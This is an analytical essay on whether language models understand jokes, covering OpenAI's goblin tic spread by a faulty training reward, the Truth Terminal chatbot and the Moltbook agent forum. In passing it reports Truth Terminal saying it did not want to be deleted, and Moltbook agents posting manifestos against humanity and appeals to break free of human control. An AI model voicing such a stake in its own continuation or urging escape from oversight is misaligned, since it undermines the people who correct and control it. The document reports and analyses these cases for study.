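The reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, yet goblins also became more common without it. OpenAI describes a feedback loop:

1. The reward favours playful answers.
2. Some of the favoured answers contain a goblin.
3. Training makes such answers more likely, so goblins appear more often in later rollouts, the answers that a model generates during training.
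4. Developers reuse some rollouts as examples for fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes still readier to write about goblins, and its next rollouts contain more of them.

The habit can spread beyond the Nerdy prompt in the fourth step. If an answer is reused without that prompt, the model learns to mention goblins without it. This is also close to what Dawkins originally meant by a meme. A word passes from one model's answers into the next model's training data, and the reward influences which answers get copied. Like the saddleback's songs, the word can spread whether or not the model understands it.

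OpenAI offers two pieces of evidence for the spread. First, it found that goblin mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. For example, if goblins started in 1 in 100 Nerdy answers and 1 in 10,000 others, and both rates tripled, they would appear in 3 in 100 Nerdy answers and 3 in 10,000 others. A real spread could therefore go almost unnoticed outside the Nerdy setting.

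The rise was less even in the released models. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions under ChatGPT's default personality rose by only 64%, according to PC Gamer. They rose by 737% under "Quirky" and 265% under "Friendly", and fell under "Efficient" and "Professional". These figures compare two released models, whereas the earlier comparison followed one model through training. Later training may have suppressed goblin mentions in the more serious personalities. Still, the habit seems to have spread mainly to personalities where jokes were welcome.

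The second piece of evidence is that GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting and still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Its fine-tuning data contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", and staff identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tics. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex that began "Never talk about goblins" and allowed mentions of creatures only where they were clearly relevant.

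GPT-5.5 shows that the habit no longer needed the Nerdy prompt, but it is weaker evidence that reused answers caused the habit, because the model may also have been trained with the faulty reward. To separate the two possible causes, OpenAI would have to train a copy of the model with the same rewards but without the goblin examples, which would be expensive.

### Rebuilding the habit in small models

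Outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's rewards, but they can test whether this sort of spread happens. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to mention goblins. They told a model to mention a goblin in every answer to ordinary user questions, then fine-tuned other copies on the answers. They trained some copies under a persona prompt, and one of these prompts was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. Other copies first learned to mention goblins with no system prompt and were then trained again under a persona. The table shows how often the models' answers to new questions mentioned goblins.

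| Goblin training | Under the persona prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt, then persona | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training under a persona alone barely affected answers under other prompts. After the earlier training, the same persona stage raised the share of those answers that mentioned goblins from 46.4% to 68.0%. Zhao and colleagues explain this with a default persona that influences a model's behaviour under every prompt. They argue that a habit spreads when training changes this default, but not when it changes only a persona that is very different from it. A bland prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant" is close to the default, and one model that learned to mention goblins under it also mentioned them in 39.4% of answers under other prompts.

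This fits OpenAI's loop fairly well. ChatGPT already mentioned goblins sometimes without the Nerdy prompt, and training on reused answers could have strengthened that habit, making it easier for later Nerdy training to carry over. The experiment shows only that such a process is possible. Its models were tiny compared with ChatGPT, they learned by imitation rather than from rewards, and every training answer contained a goblin. Still, it suggests that the Nerdy reward might have affected only Nerdy answers if goblins had not also appeared in ordinary ones.

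Zhao and colleagues also largely prevented the spread by adding a penalty for changing how the model answered with no system prompt. The rate of goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56.0% to 61.0%.

### What people outside OpenAI saw

Some independent evidence supports the increase. Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, plotted its own traffic and confirmed that GPT models had been using "goblin", "gremlin" and "troll" more. Arena had not told the models to avoid mentioning creatures, according to a statement quoted in *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*. Gizmodo's *Never talk about goblins* reported that a Google employee searched his chat logs and found that an agent running on GPT-5.5 had written "goblin" to him several times in one day.

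The LessWrong post's author asked five GPT models several short questions, ten times each. When asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times. When asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, it never mentioned goblins. The author concluded that the habit was probably not a by-product of training on ratings, because such a by-product should have appeared in these answers. OpenAI's explanation, which came soon after, suggested that it was a by-product of that training.

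The tests were probably poorly suited to detecting the habit, because the models used goblins as metaphors for other things. A person who calls every problem a nightmare won't necessarily bring up nightmares when asked for a topic. The author also set the models to reason at length before answering, but Arena found the increase especially noticeable without that setting, according to Techflie's *OpenAI really really really wants GPT 5.5 to stop randomly talking about* (2026). This is a blog post, so it is a weak source for the detail.

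### Why a model says it, and whether it gets it

A faulty reward can explain why a model says "goblin" so often, but you need other evidence to find out whether the model understands what it is saying. Suppose a plumber once got a laugh by calling a blocked drain a crime scene, and has called most blocked drains that ever since. He may have forgotten the laugh that started the habit, but he can still know what the phrase means and avoid it in a house that the police have just left. His apprentice may repeat the phrase just as often without seeing the joke.

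The same goes for the models. One user quoted GPT-5.5 as writing, "I'll keep babysitting it rather than leave a little perf gremlin running unattended", where "perf" is short for performance. (An OpenAI engineer replied that he thought they had fixed this.) The metaphor is apt because gremlins are small and cause trouble in machines when nobody is looking. A reward may have made the model far more likely to choose it over "slow process", but it still fits. Another example from Techflie, "goblin bandwidth", is harder to defend, as is a goblin in an answer about the time in Perth, one of the training examples that Zhao and colleagues produced by demanding a goblin in every reply.

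In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) define a verbal tic as a recurring expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need". They recommend counting both how many responses contain the expression and how many contain it where it is unnecessary or inappropriate. If 30 answers in 1,000 mention goblins and readers find 6 of them out of place, the first rate is 3% and the second is 0.6%. OpenAI has published figures only for the first rate. Its closest statement about the second rate is that most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate.

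The figures for each personality are a little evidence that the model fits goblins to the tone, since they became more common in the playful settings and rarer in the businesslike ones. But a model that had merely learned to write "goblin" after certain prompts, whatever the sentence was about, could show the same pattern. Altered cases would again be more informative. One could write the same request for oven advice in the voice of a cheerful home cook and of someone whose kitchen has just burned down, then check whether the model leaves out the "filthy little goblins" in the second case.

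*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes one hypothesis that the models try hard to write well "without really understanding good writing", and so become fixated on a trick or two. This is plausible, because a good writer gets tired of repeating a trick. But a writer has to remember using a trick to get tired of it, and a model usually answers one user without seeing its answers to others. A goblin may be charming in a single answer, and the repetition shows only across thousands of them. The training reward may also have been at fault, if it scored the mere mention of a goblin or similar creature as wit.

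### Did the models know?

A model can know that it has a habit without knowing where the habit came from. These models could hardly have known the origin of theirs, because a model doesn't read the scores its answers receive in training. If a user asked GPT-5.5 why it had written "perf gremlin", it could answer that gremlins are known for causing trouble in machines. This kind of answer, which people give too, would explain why the metaphor works but not why the model wrote about creatures so often.

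OpenAI reports no test of whether the models knew that they talked about goblins a lot. The closest evidence is the models' answers to another question in the LessWrong post, which asked for a favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n". GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" in eight of ten attempts and GPT-5.4 in three. GPT-5.5 never chose it and preferred "garden". In actual use the order was reversed, and GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins the most. Ten attempts at an odd question prove little, and a favourite word need not be a frequent one, but these answers would have been a poor guide to how often each model mentioned goblins.

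A proper test would be to ask each model, in a fresh conversation, which images it overuses, and compare the answers with counts from its real output. GPT-5.2 would serve as a control because it mentioned goblins far less often, so its answers should not include them.

This test can no longer be run cleanly on newer models, because they may have trained on OpenAI's explanation, the news reports and the jokes, including one from its chief executive Sam Altman that GPT-6 would have "extra goblins". A newer model could say that GPT models overuse goblins because it had read so, even if it no longer had the habit itself. It is also unclear how much the habit has faded. Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements of the newest models, and the complaints they describe about GPT-6 Astra's writing are about dense wording and repeated explanations. A fair test of self-knowledge now needs a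 habit that nobody has written about, so researchers have to create one by fine-tuning.

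## Truth Terminal: a model that preached an internet joke

Truth Terminal, a chatbot, promoted a mock religion about an obscene internet joke in its posts on X. Nobody at OpenAI meant ChatGPT to joke about goblins so often, but Truth Terminal owed much more to the choices of its maker, Andy Ayrey, a developer and artist from New Zealand. The account won a $50,000 grant and inspired a cryptocurrency that was briefly worth over a billion dollars. Journalists have told the story many times, but they disagree about some basic facts.

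### Two copies of Claude and a shock image

In March 2024, Ayrey set two copies of Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, talking to each other and published the conversations on a website called Infinite Backrooms. The name comes from an internet horror story about an endless maze of yellow rooms. According to a profile of Ayrey in Pirate Wires, he prompted one copy with themes such as self-awareness and had the other simulate a computer. The profile describes only prompting, although some accounts say he fine-tuned Claude. Prompting doesn't change a model's internal numbers, so what the two copies knew about internet culture came mostly from Anthropic's training.

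Ayrey told Pirate Wires that about a third of some 9,000 conversations drifted towards Hinduism, Taoism and Buddhism. Claude models in general may have this tendency. Stuff's *AI models might be drawn to spiritual bliss* (2025) discusses a similar pattern that Anthropic reported in a later model, Claude Opus 4.

In one conversation, the two copies invented a religion about "goatse", an obscene photograph that early web users tricked each other into opening. In their "Goatse Gospels", gazing at the picture brings spiritual insight, because "The profane is the sacred, the sacred profane". The joke works quite well because it applies the language of mystical contemplation to a picture that most people saw by accident and regretted seeing.

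Ayrey noticed this conversation among thousands, decided it was "quite a sticky meme", and wrote a paper about religions invented by language models. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin* says he co-wrote the paper with Truth Terminal. According to other accounts, a separate copy of Claude helped him, and the paper later became part of Truth Terminal's training data. If those accounts are right about the training data, Truth Terminal can't have co-written the paper.

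### What Ayrey trained, and on what

Ayrey then fine-tuned an open model on his side of the conversations with Claude, to create a model of himself that could talk to Claude in his place. By his account, a coding mistake meant that the training data consisted mostly of messages that Claude had refused to go along with, such as requests for goatse memes with Minions, the yellow cartoon characters. He had hoped for a curious and reflective copy of himself, but the model resembled him as a provocative teenager.

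The open model behind Truth Terminal's early posts was almost certainly the 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3. Siwei Guai Guai (2024) names that model in *A few sentences made top Silicon Valley investors shell out $50,000*, written three days before Meta released Llama 3.1. Several other sources name Llama 3.1, but Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) is dated 23 July, and Know Your Meme's *Truth Terminal* reproduces the account's first post from 17 June. Ayrey may have switched models later. Know Your Meme is wrong to say that the bot runs on Claude 3, and Pirate Wires dates the account about a month too late.

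The amount of training data is less clear. Agnew's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* quotes Ayrey's estimate of "maybe 500 megabytes". MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet* reports more than 500 pages from Infinite Backrooms, plus other writings, and another account gives about 500 conversations. At roughly six characters a word, 500 megabytes of plain text is over 80 million words, while 500 pages is about 250,000. Perhaps somebody misheard the unit and others repeated the number.

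### The grant and the coin

On 8 July 2024, Ayrey posted Truth Terminal's ideas for spending $5 million, which included property, an AI laboratory devoted to "existential hope" and a film about the "goatse singularity". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen shared the post with the words "FREE @truth_terminal". Truth Terminal then posted a proposal to buy Andreessen, a retraction when he asked about it, and a budget for a computer, improvements to the model and a cash reserve. Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin on 10 July. Ayrey confirmed that it had arrived, according to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*.

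The model's grasp of money was uneven. MDZ reports that when Andreessen asked where to send the bitcoin, the model made up an address, and Ayrey had to create a real one and correct the post. The next day the model wrote to Ayrey that it wanted a yacht. Siwei Guai Guai recounts that when Ayrey replied that $50,000 wouldn't buy one, the model responded with a question about cheaper yachts.

In October, the account posted about a new species called "Goatseus Maximus". Somebody created a cryptocurrency with that name, GOAT for short, and tagged the account, which began to promote the coin. Ayrey denied creating it. The coin's total value rose to over $150 million within days and $1.3 billion at its peak, according to Pirate Wires.

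The money in the project's wallet came from donations by traders, according to the Daily Dot. Many of them hoped that a mention from the account would raise the value of their own coins. Headlines about the first AI millionaire made this sound like a business success, but the Daily Dot warned that "Not all the details check out." According to MDZ, Ayrey created the wallet that received the GOAT and never gave the model access to it. The fortune is evidence of the traders' enthusiasm, but it doesn't show whether the model understood the joke or the money.

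Since then, Ayrey has taken more control of the model's affairs. He added a filter to reduce its exchanges about cryptocurrency, and in January 2025 he set up a foundation that lets it make contracts through human custodians. MDZ calls the foundation the Truth Collective and reports that the account has 250,000 followers. Ayrey also sold the model's holdings of Fartcoin, another token its posts inspired, in a private deal. Jakobson reports in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future* that the buyer had to agree to hold the tokens responsibly.

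### How far did Ayrey choose the posts?

The account did not post autonomously at first, although MDZ describes it as doing so. In July 2024 Ayrey wrote that "there's no unsupervised posting yet", and Siwei Guai Guai reported that Ayrey reviewed the model's posts and released only some of them. His later comments suggest that he kept doing this in some form. In 2025 Pirate Wires quoted him on "some of the stuff that I don't let Truth Terminal tweet".

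He also steered the text while the model was writing it. He told Agnew, "I select branches on this, find the salient parts and create completions". A language model picks each token partly at random, so it can continue the same text in many ways. A person can generate several continuations, keep the most promising, and have the model carry on from there. Ayrey hasn't said how many continuations he usually looked at, but if he chose among ten at five successive points, for example, the result would be one of 100,000 possible texts.

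The jokes still came from the model, since Ayrey could choose only from what it produced. If it had produced only gibberish, he would have had no jokes to choose from. But the posts can't show that the model could tell its good jokes from its bad ones, because Ayrey may have made that judgement.

### Invention or repetition?

Truth Terminal seems to have extended the joke, which is the best evidence that it understood it. "Goatseus Maximus" gives the shock image a mock-Latin species name. "Goatse singularity" combines the image with the singularity, a predicted moment when machine intelligence grows beyond human control. Both phrases suit the joke because, like the original gospel, they treat something crude as a subject for science or prophecy.

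But Claude wrote the gospel. If Truth Terminal's training data included that conversation and Ayrey's paper about it, it contained both the joke and an explanation of why the joke was interesting. Either phrase might also have been in the data, in which case the model could repeat it without inventing anything. The contamination is worse here than in the benchmark tests because somebody chose the material and trained the model on it.

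The account's use of the joke also looks a lot like repetition. Know Your Meme shows a later conversation in which a copy of Claude reprimands Truth Terminal for continually bringing up the image. But repetition doesn't rule out understanding, since plenty of people understand a joke and still tell it too often, and repetition is a normal part of preaching.

Repetition cannot explain everything the account posted. When Andreessen asked whether it still wanted to buy him, the model could not have copied its answer from the training data. The reply shows that the model could follow a conversation and keep up a comic premise. Llama 3 probably had that ability before Ayrey fine-tuned it, and the reply is weak evidence about whether the model understood the shock image.

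Pirate Wires calls Truth Terminal "extremely memetically aware", apparently meaning that it was fluent in internet culture, but fluency alone is not memetic awareness. Stuff cites the computer scientist Drew McDermott's warning about this sort of label. In the 1970s he accused AI engineers of "wishful mnemonics", such as naming a piece of code an "understanding module" and then assuming that it understood.

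### "Very grateful to be human"

One of Truth Terminal's posts begins, "I had a weird dream last night, I was a machine learning model". In the dream, the model keeps repeating the same moves as it tries to learn the board game Go. The narrator wakes up relieved, and the post ends, "I am very grateful to be human."

The post is literally false, but neither "lie" nor "mistake" seems the right word for it. In *Role play with large language models*, Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds (2023) suggest a better description, which is to think of a chatbot as playing a character. The model has learned from text in the voices of countless real and fictional people, and it continues a conversation the way a character who fits the text so far might. When the character says "I", it need not refer to the model, just as an actor who says "I am the Prince of Denmark" isn't making a claim about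 himself.

The comparison with an actor is imperfect, because the model may not have settled on one character. Shanahan and his co-authors illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot says it has thought of an object and answers questions about it. If the user has it generate the final answer again, it may name a different object that also fits the earlier answers. A person would normally have one object in mind throughout, but the chatbot's earlier answers only narrowed down the possibilities. Its earlier replies in a conversation can narrow down its character in the same way.

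This fits the dream post well. Ayrey trained the model on his own side of his chats, so it learned to write as a human. It also started from a base model, which lacks the further training that makes ChatGPT act as an assistant. Pirate Wires explains that a base model asked for help with homework might reply "I have to get it done tonight", as another student would. Humans write nearly all posts about strange dreams, so the most likely narrator is a human.

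An instruction just before the post may explain the rest. According to a log of the session, it told the model that it sometimes gets "stuck on one thread of thought" and should always return to Twitter. The model then wrote a post about being stuck in a loop. This could be a clever joke, with the model writing as a human who had a nightmare about being a machine that repeats itself. It could also be ordinary continuation, with the loop coming from the instruction and the human from the fine-tuning, which readers would enjoy just as much.

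The same explanation helps with the statements that alarmed or charmed people most. Ayrey told Agnew that soon after he first switched the model on, it said that it didn't want him to delete it and felt sad when he turned it off. Pirate Wires reports that the account once promoted a token because another user had threatened to throw the AI into a bathtub with a microwave. That threat couldn't harm software running on rented servers, but a character in a comic scene might well give in to it. Role-play can still have real consequences, since traders may have bought the token.

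Role-play doesn't tell us whether the model understood the joke. An actor can deliver a pun he doesn't understand if someone else wrote it, but he needs some wit himself to improvise as a witty character every night. Similarly, a model that could reliably play someone who understands goatse jokes, including in new situations, would have functional understanding of them. Role-play does raise doubts about whether anyone meant the joke, and so whether it counts as an allusion by Irwin's definition, since the intention might belong to the character or to Ayrey.

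### Tests that the published posts don't allow

The simplest way to check for repetition would be to search the training data. If "Goatseus Maximus" and "goatse singularity" weren't in it, the model deserves more credit for them. A second copy of Llama 3, trained on the same data without the gospel and the paper, would show how much of the preaching came from those documents. The continuations that Ayrey rejected would show how much his selection mattered. If most were about as good as the ones he posted, it mattered little, but if most were nonsense, the account's wit was largely his.

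Someone could test the model's understanding by giving it altered versions of the joke. For example, a gospel about a photograph of a teapot keeps the solemn tone but loses the contrast between sacred and obscene. A model that understood the original should recognize that this contrast is missing, while one that had learned only the style would presumably write about the teapot in the same way.

To test for role-play, researchers could run the model many times from the same point in the log of the dream post. If the narrator were sometimes a human and sometimes a machine, the claim to be human would look like one possible continuation rather than a settled belief. Researchers could also prompt the model to write as a shy librarian, and check whether it still explained the joke correctly when asked but no longer brought it up. If it did, that would suggest that the model understood the joke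 and had preached it as part of playing a character.

The published accounts contain almost none of this evidence. They provide posts that Ayrey approved, his recollections, and conflicting descriptions of the training data. Llama 3 is an open model, so other people could train the comparison copy, but they would need Ayrey's data.

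## Moltbook: jokes and a mock religion among AI agents

Moltbook is an internet forum for AI agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them take actions such as sending messages or running programs. It opened on 28 January 2026. Ayrey reviewed Truth Terminal's posts before they appeared, but on Moltbook thousands of agents could post and reply to each other without human review. Within days the forum had a mock religion about lobsters, manifestos against humanity, and long discussions of whether the agents were conscious. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". These jokes and doctrines would be better evidence of understanding than posts one person had picked, if the agents really developed them together.

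### How agents posted, and how people could steer them

Moltbook works much like Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic communities called "submolts". People were only supposed to watch. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that turns a language model into a personal assistant. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), these agents had other jobs, such as writing code, and used the forum on the side.

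An agent got its guidance from two text files. SOUL.md described its personality, including its tone and interests. SKILL.md, which Moltbook supplied, contained instructions for using the forum and suggestions for posts, such as "start a discussion about AI/agent life". A timer called the heartbeat periodically prompted the agent to read recent posts and decide whether to write anything.

People could influence the posts in several ways:

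- An owner could write a personality file that made the agent a prophet or a revolutionary.
- An owner could tell the agent what to post.
- Anyone with an agent's API key (a password for programs) could post under its name without using a language model at all.
- One person could run hundreds of accounts with a script.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) cites a finding by the security company Wiz that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have, or about 88 each. Wiz could count them because Moltbook had left its database unprotected, which also let outsiders post as any agent. The site went offline on 31 January to fix this, and reset every agent's key.

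### The Church of Molt

The lobsters came from the software's branding. OpenClaw had been called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, and lobsters moult, or shed their shells, as they grow. On 29 January, a post read, "The Church of Molt is open. 63 Prophet seats remain." The post used the name Crustafarians for the believers, which resembles Pastafarianism, a much older parody religion that worships a Flying Spaghetti Monster.

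*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026), a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes the church's teachings. The church has five Tenets and a lobster god called Lorb. It teaches that consciousness is a kind of moulting, and believers hope to live on through backups of SOUL.md.

This is quite a good joke because it applies the language of salvation to an ordinary backup. A language model doesn't remember a conversation after it ends unless the software saves something and later puts it back into the model's input. An OpenClaw agent therefore sheds its conversations and keeps its files. One of these files is named after the soul, and the agent's owner can copy it to another computer.

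The church was also tiny, with 153 posts and 51 subscribers, about 0.1% of the posts and 0.2% of the agents in Zhang and colleagues' data. Talk about consciousness was far more common. Zhang and colleagues classified 12.9% of posts as about consciousness and agency, and 29.2% of posts used words such as "consciousness" or "autonomy".

Such posts are weak evidence about what the agents were like. SKILL.md had suggested the topic, models are trained on a great deal of writing about conscious machines, and an agent may be playing a character, as Truth Terminal seems to have done when it wrote that it was human. When Zhang and colleagues divided the agents into four groups by how much they used this language, the top group interacted with 38% fewer partners than the next one down.

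### Was a person behind it?

News reports often repeated that 54.8% of active agents showed signs of human influence and only 15.3% appeared autonomous. These figures come from Ning Li, a researcher at Tsinghua University, who classified agents by the timing of their posts. The idea is that an agent woken by its heartbeat should post at regular intervals, while a person will prompt it at odd times. For each agent, Li calculated the coefficient of variation:

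CoV = (standard deviation of the gaps between posts) / (average gap)

An agent with four gaps of 4 hours each has a CoV of 0. One with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but a CoV well above 1. Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced, which left 29.9% in between. Only the 9,838 of 55,932 authors with at least five posts could be scored, so the 54.8% represents less than a tenth of all authors.

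The cut-offs are hard to defend, because the heartbeat only wakes an agent to decide whether to post. Suppose an agent posts after each check with probability *p*, regardless of what it did before. The CoV of its gaps is then √(1 − *p*). If it posts after a quarter of its checks, its CoV is about 0.87, which is too high to count as autonomous even though nobody is prompting it. It would have to post after more than three quarters of its checks to get below 0.5. A spammer's script, on the other hand, can post at perfectly regular intervals and count as autonomous, and so can an agent whose owner has told it in SOUL.md to preach.

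The shutdown makes the scores even less reliable. An agent that posted every four hours throughout the fourteen-day study, except during the 44-hour shutdown, would have 73 gaps of four hours and one of 44. Its CoV would be about 1.02, so Li's rule would classify it as human-influenced despite its regular schedule. An agent with a shorter history would score even higher. The method as Li describes it removes only gaps shorter than a second, so the 44-hour gap would stay in the data. The shutdown may be why only 9.2% of agents looked autonomous in the period that included it, compared with 47.9% and 39.3% in two later periods.

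Li relies on the same shutdown to validate the method. Owners had to enter new keys, so agents with attentive owners should have come back first. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. But the shutdown left a long gap in the record of any agent that had also posted before it, which raised that agent's CoV. The 36.9% also doesn't match the final results, in which 54.8% of agents were irregular.

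The dates are doubtful too. Li says the site was down from the afternoon of 31 January until the early afternoon of 3 February, which is about 68 hours rather than 44. A restart on 2 February would fit both the 44 hours and the data in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* by Li, Li and Zhou (2026), which show almost 20,000 active agents that day. If the site did restart then, Li's "first six hours" began a day after the restart.

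A version of Ning Li's paper dated five days earlier classified 26.5% of agents as autonomous and 36.8% as human-influenced. It also found that irregular agents were more likely to have owners with no followers on X, and that their posts had more of the promotional language Li took as a sign of human prompting. Both links disappeared in the later version, which used more data and stricter rules. Li acknowledges having no set of posts known to be autonomous or human-prompted to check the method against.

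The percentages are therefore not very reliable, but other evidence suggests that people were heavily involved. One sign is the number of agents per owner. Zhang and colleagues also found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, though this may be partly because owners switched their computers off at night.

Li also looked for the first post on each of six topics that had attracted attention, including the church, and reported that none came from a clearly autonomous agent. But Li could classify the posting times of only four of the first posters. Three, including the church's first poster, posted irregularly, and the fourth fell between regular and irregular. If 15.3% of agents are autonomous, a random sample of four would include no autonomous agents about half the time. Li adds that the founding post's absurd humour looks like human writing, but two copies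 of Claude wrote the equally absurd "Goatse Gospels". A person may well have started the church, but this evidence is far from proof.

### Words about institutions

Other agents could have taken up the religion, whoever started it. Zhang and colleagues claim that agents "spontaneously" developed governance, economies and organised religion within three to five days. They studied 27,269 agents, 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments from the first nine days, using keywords to find ten kinds of social behaviour. They counted 99,952 mentions of governance, 99,379 of the economy, 19,988 of religion, and 8,849 of humour and culture.

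These figures count words rather than institutions, so an agent that proposes a constitution adds to the governance count even if nobody replies. Zhang and colleagues were aware of the difference and wrote of an "illusion of sociality". In their data, 88.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and only 4.1% of the pairs of agents that interacted did so in both directions. Nearly half of the communities went silent within an hour of being created. According to Zhang and colleagues' conference slides, about half of the comments were copies of a template.

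*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the topics of 122,438 posts from roughly the first week. A program sorted the English post titles into 150 groups by meaning, and two researchers combined the groups into six themes. Identity and consciousness was one of the most prominent, alongside more practical themes such as software tools, markets and security. The tone was mostly neutral, and agents rarely had sustained exchanges. The study is useful for seeing what agents wrote about, but it can't show whether they got these topics from each other, from their instructions or from training.

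A later study suggests that a few accounts can make a theme look more widely shared than it is. In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, Cha and Kim (2026) used a language model to code 1,706 posts from April and early May, looking for those that treated AI agents as a group with common interests, such as rights or threats. Only 26 of the 227 accounts in the main analysis made a strong claim of this kind, and two of them wrote 44% of the claims. The coding was uncertain, since a second model confirmed only 19 of 50 posts marked as strong claims. Cha and Kim had also planned to test whether distinctive phrases spread between communities, but did not.

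### Do agents influence one another?

Li, Li and Zhou tested for influence more directly, using about 290,000 posts and 1.8 million comments up to 8 February. They converted each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for posts with similar meanings. They compared each agent's next ten posts with the most and least popular of its previous ten. If agents learned from votes, their new posts should have become more similar to their popular ones. The posts moved no further in that direction than when the researchers shuffled the votes at random.

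Another test compared up to twenty posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with those it wrote afterwards. The later posts were no more similar to the post it had commented on than expected by chance. Li, Li and Zhou call this "interaction without influence".

These results are good evidence that the agents rarely changed their subjects or general style in response to each other, but weaker evidence about jokes. An agent that occasionally ended a post about databases with "praise the Claw" would still be writing about databases, and the catchphrase could easily go undetected in an average over twenty posts.

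*Mind Viruses* (2026) looked for messages that asked agents to copy them, like chain letters. Of 1.4 million posts up to 18 March, it set aside half as spam mentioning a single cryptocurrency token. A keyword search narrowed the rest to about 35,000 candidates, and a language model judged which were real attempts to spread. In every case, one agent or a few wrote most of the posts, and new copies stopped appearing soon after those agents stopped posting. The paper concludes that spread from agent to agent "seems non-existent". This result is strong for chain letters but may not apply to jokes, which people usually repeat because they like them, without being told to.

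*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents over a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced them. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that votes had no effect. The longer period may explain some of the difference, and so may the choice of measures, since an agent could copy the layout of successful posts without changing what it writes about.

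A community can also develop a common style because similar agents join it, without any of them adapting. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) favours this explanation for communities' distinct language. Shared software could also produce a common style. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that agents' behaviour changed overnight when Moltbook's firm rules changed, but their uniform vocabulary and flattering tone persisted and probably came from the underlying models.

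Common causes like these make it easy to overestimate how much phrases spread from agent to agent. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) treats a phrase of two to five words as spreading if it appears in posts by at least two agents, and takes the earliest post as the source. By this rule, "my human", the agents' usual name for an owner, would count as a very successful meme, even though thousands of agents could start using it without reading each other's posts. The phrase comes from a suggestion in SKILL.md, "share something you helped your human with today".

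### A culture, or a copy of one?

Supporters of the culture claim can point to Crustafarianism, a religion that no human community had before, with its own god, scripture and afterlife. Critics reply that the agents were reproducing what they had read. The programmer Simon Willison thought they were acting out science-fiction scenarios from their training data. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) summarises evidence that agents drifted from their assigned roles towards behaviour typical of that data. Crustafarianism fits this explanation well, since the training data presumably included parody religions, forum in-jokes and stories about machines that fear losing their memories.

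A culture can borrow from older material, as Pastafarianism did from existing religions, but its later posts must depend on earlier ones. If a thousand agents separately make lobster jokes because their software is named after a lobster's moult, they have the jokes in common but haven't passed them on. One could test for this by running the same agents, with the same files, on a copy of the forum where they couldn't see each other's posts. If they still produced lobster religions, seeing each other's posts had little effect.

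In a culture, in the sense needed here, members have to adopt things from each other, vary them, remember them and notice when someone gets them wrong. This requires more than the simple copying Dawkins described.

There is little evidence that agents took up the church from each other. Its 51 subscribers show some interest, but agents can subscribe without understanding it, and one person could own several of them. Large numbers of similar posts are also weak evidence. Zhang and colleagues found that a single operation had posted the same message for minting a cryptocurrency token (creating new units of it) 2,411 times under 136 names. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) warns that a forum can also look sociable when many agents react to the same popular post without engaging with each other.

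**Variation** is the most promising of the four, because the religion grew from an announcement about Prophet seats into a set of doctrines that fit together. The backups, for example, give the moulting idea a consequence. If different agents added these parts after reading the earlier ones, they understood the joke well enough to extend it. If one agent or its owner wrote most of them, the religion is more like a short story. A record of who added each doctrine, and what they had read first, could show which happened, but the number of posts can't.

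**Memory.** Individual agents can keep notes, but they seem to have had very little shared memory of the forum. Li, Li and Zhou published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received any comments, five of those had comments that mentioned a user or post, and only one received references to real users or posts. With so many posts unanswered, this is a weak test of what agents knew, but the invented references suggest that some agents were not recalling real users or posts. Moltbook's design probably contributed, because agents mostly saw new posts. In Ning Li's data, 85.9% of first contacts between two agents happened on a post with fewer than ten votes.

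The church faded quickly. Ning Li found that the share of posts and comments containing its vocabulary fell from 0.51% before the shutdown to 0.18% afterwards. Li takes this as a sign that people had been keeping the church going, but people on forums abandon jokes just as fast, and the many new agents that had arrived in the meantime could also explain the drop.

**Correction of misuse.** *Form Without Function* found that agents hardly ever argued, while Feng and colleagues found that they enforced community norms. Even if they did, telling an agent that its post belongs elsewhere is much easier than noticing that it has misunderstood a joke. The closest evidence comes from replies to posts that Zhang and colleagues classed as attacks, such as appeals to break free of human control. About 17% of the replies discussed the ideas philosophically, and 7.5% warned against the posts or reported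 them. Agents that treat most things as interesting topics would probably be poor at correcting each other.

This would be easy to test with the religion. Someone could announce, in the church's name, that true believers must delete their backups. An agent that knew the doctrine should object that this removes the afterlife, or suspect a parody, while one that had learned only the style would probably praise the Claw and agree.

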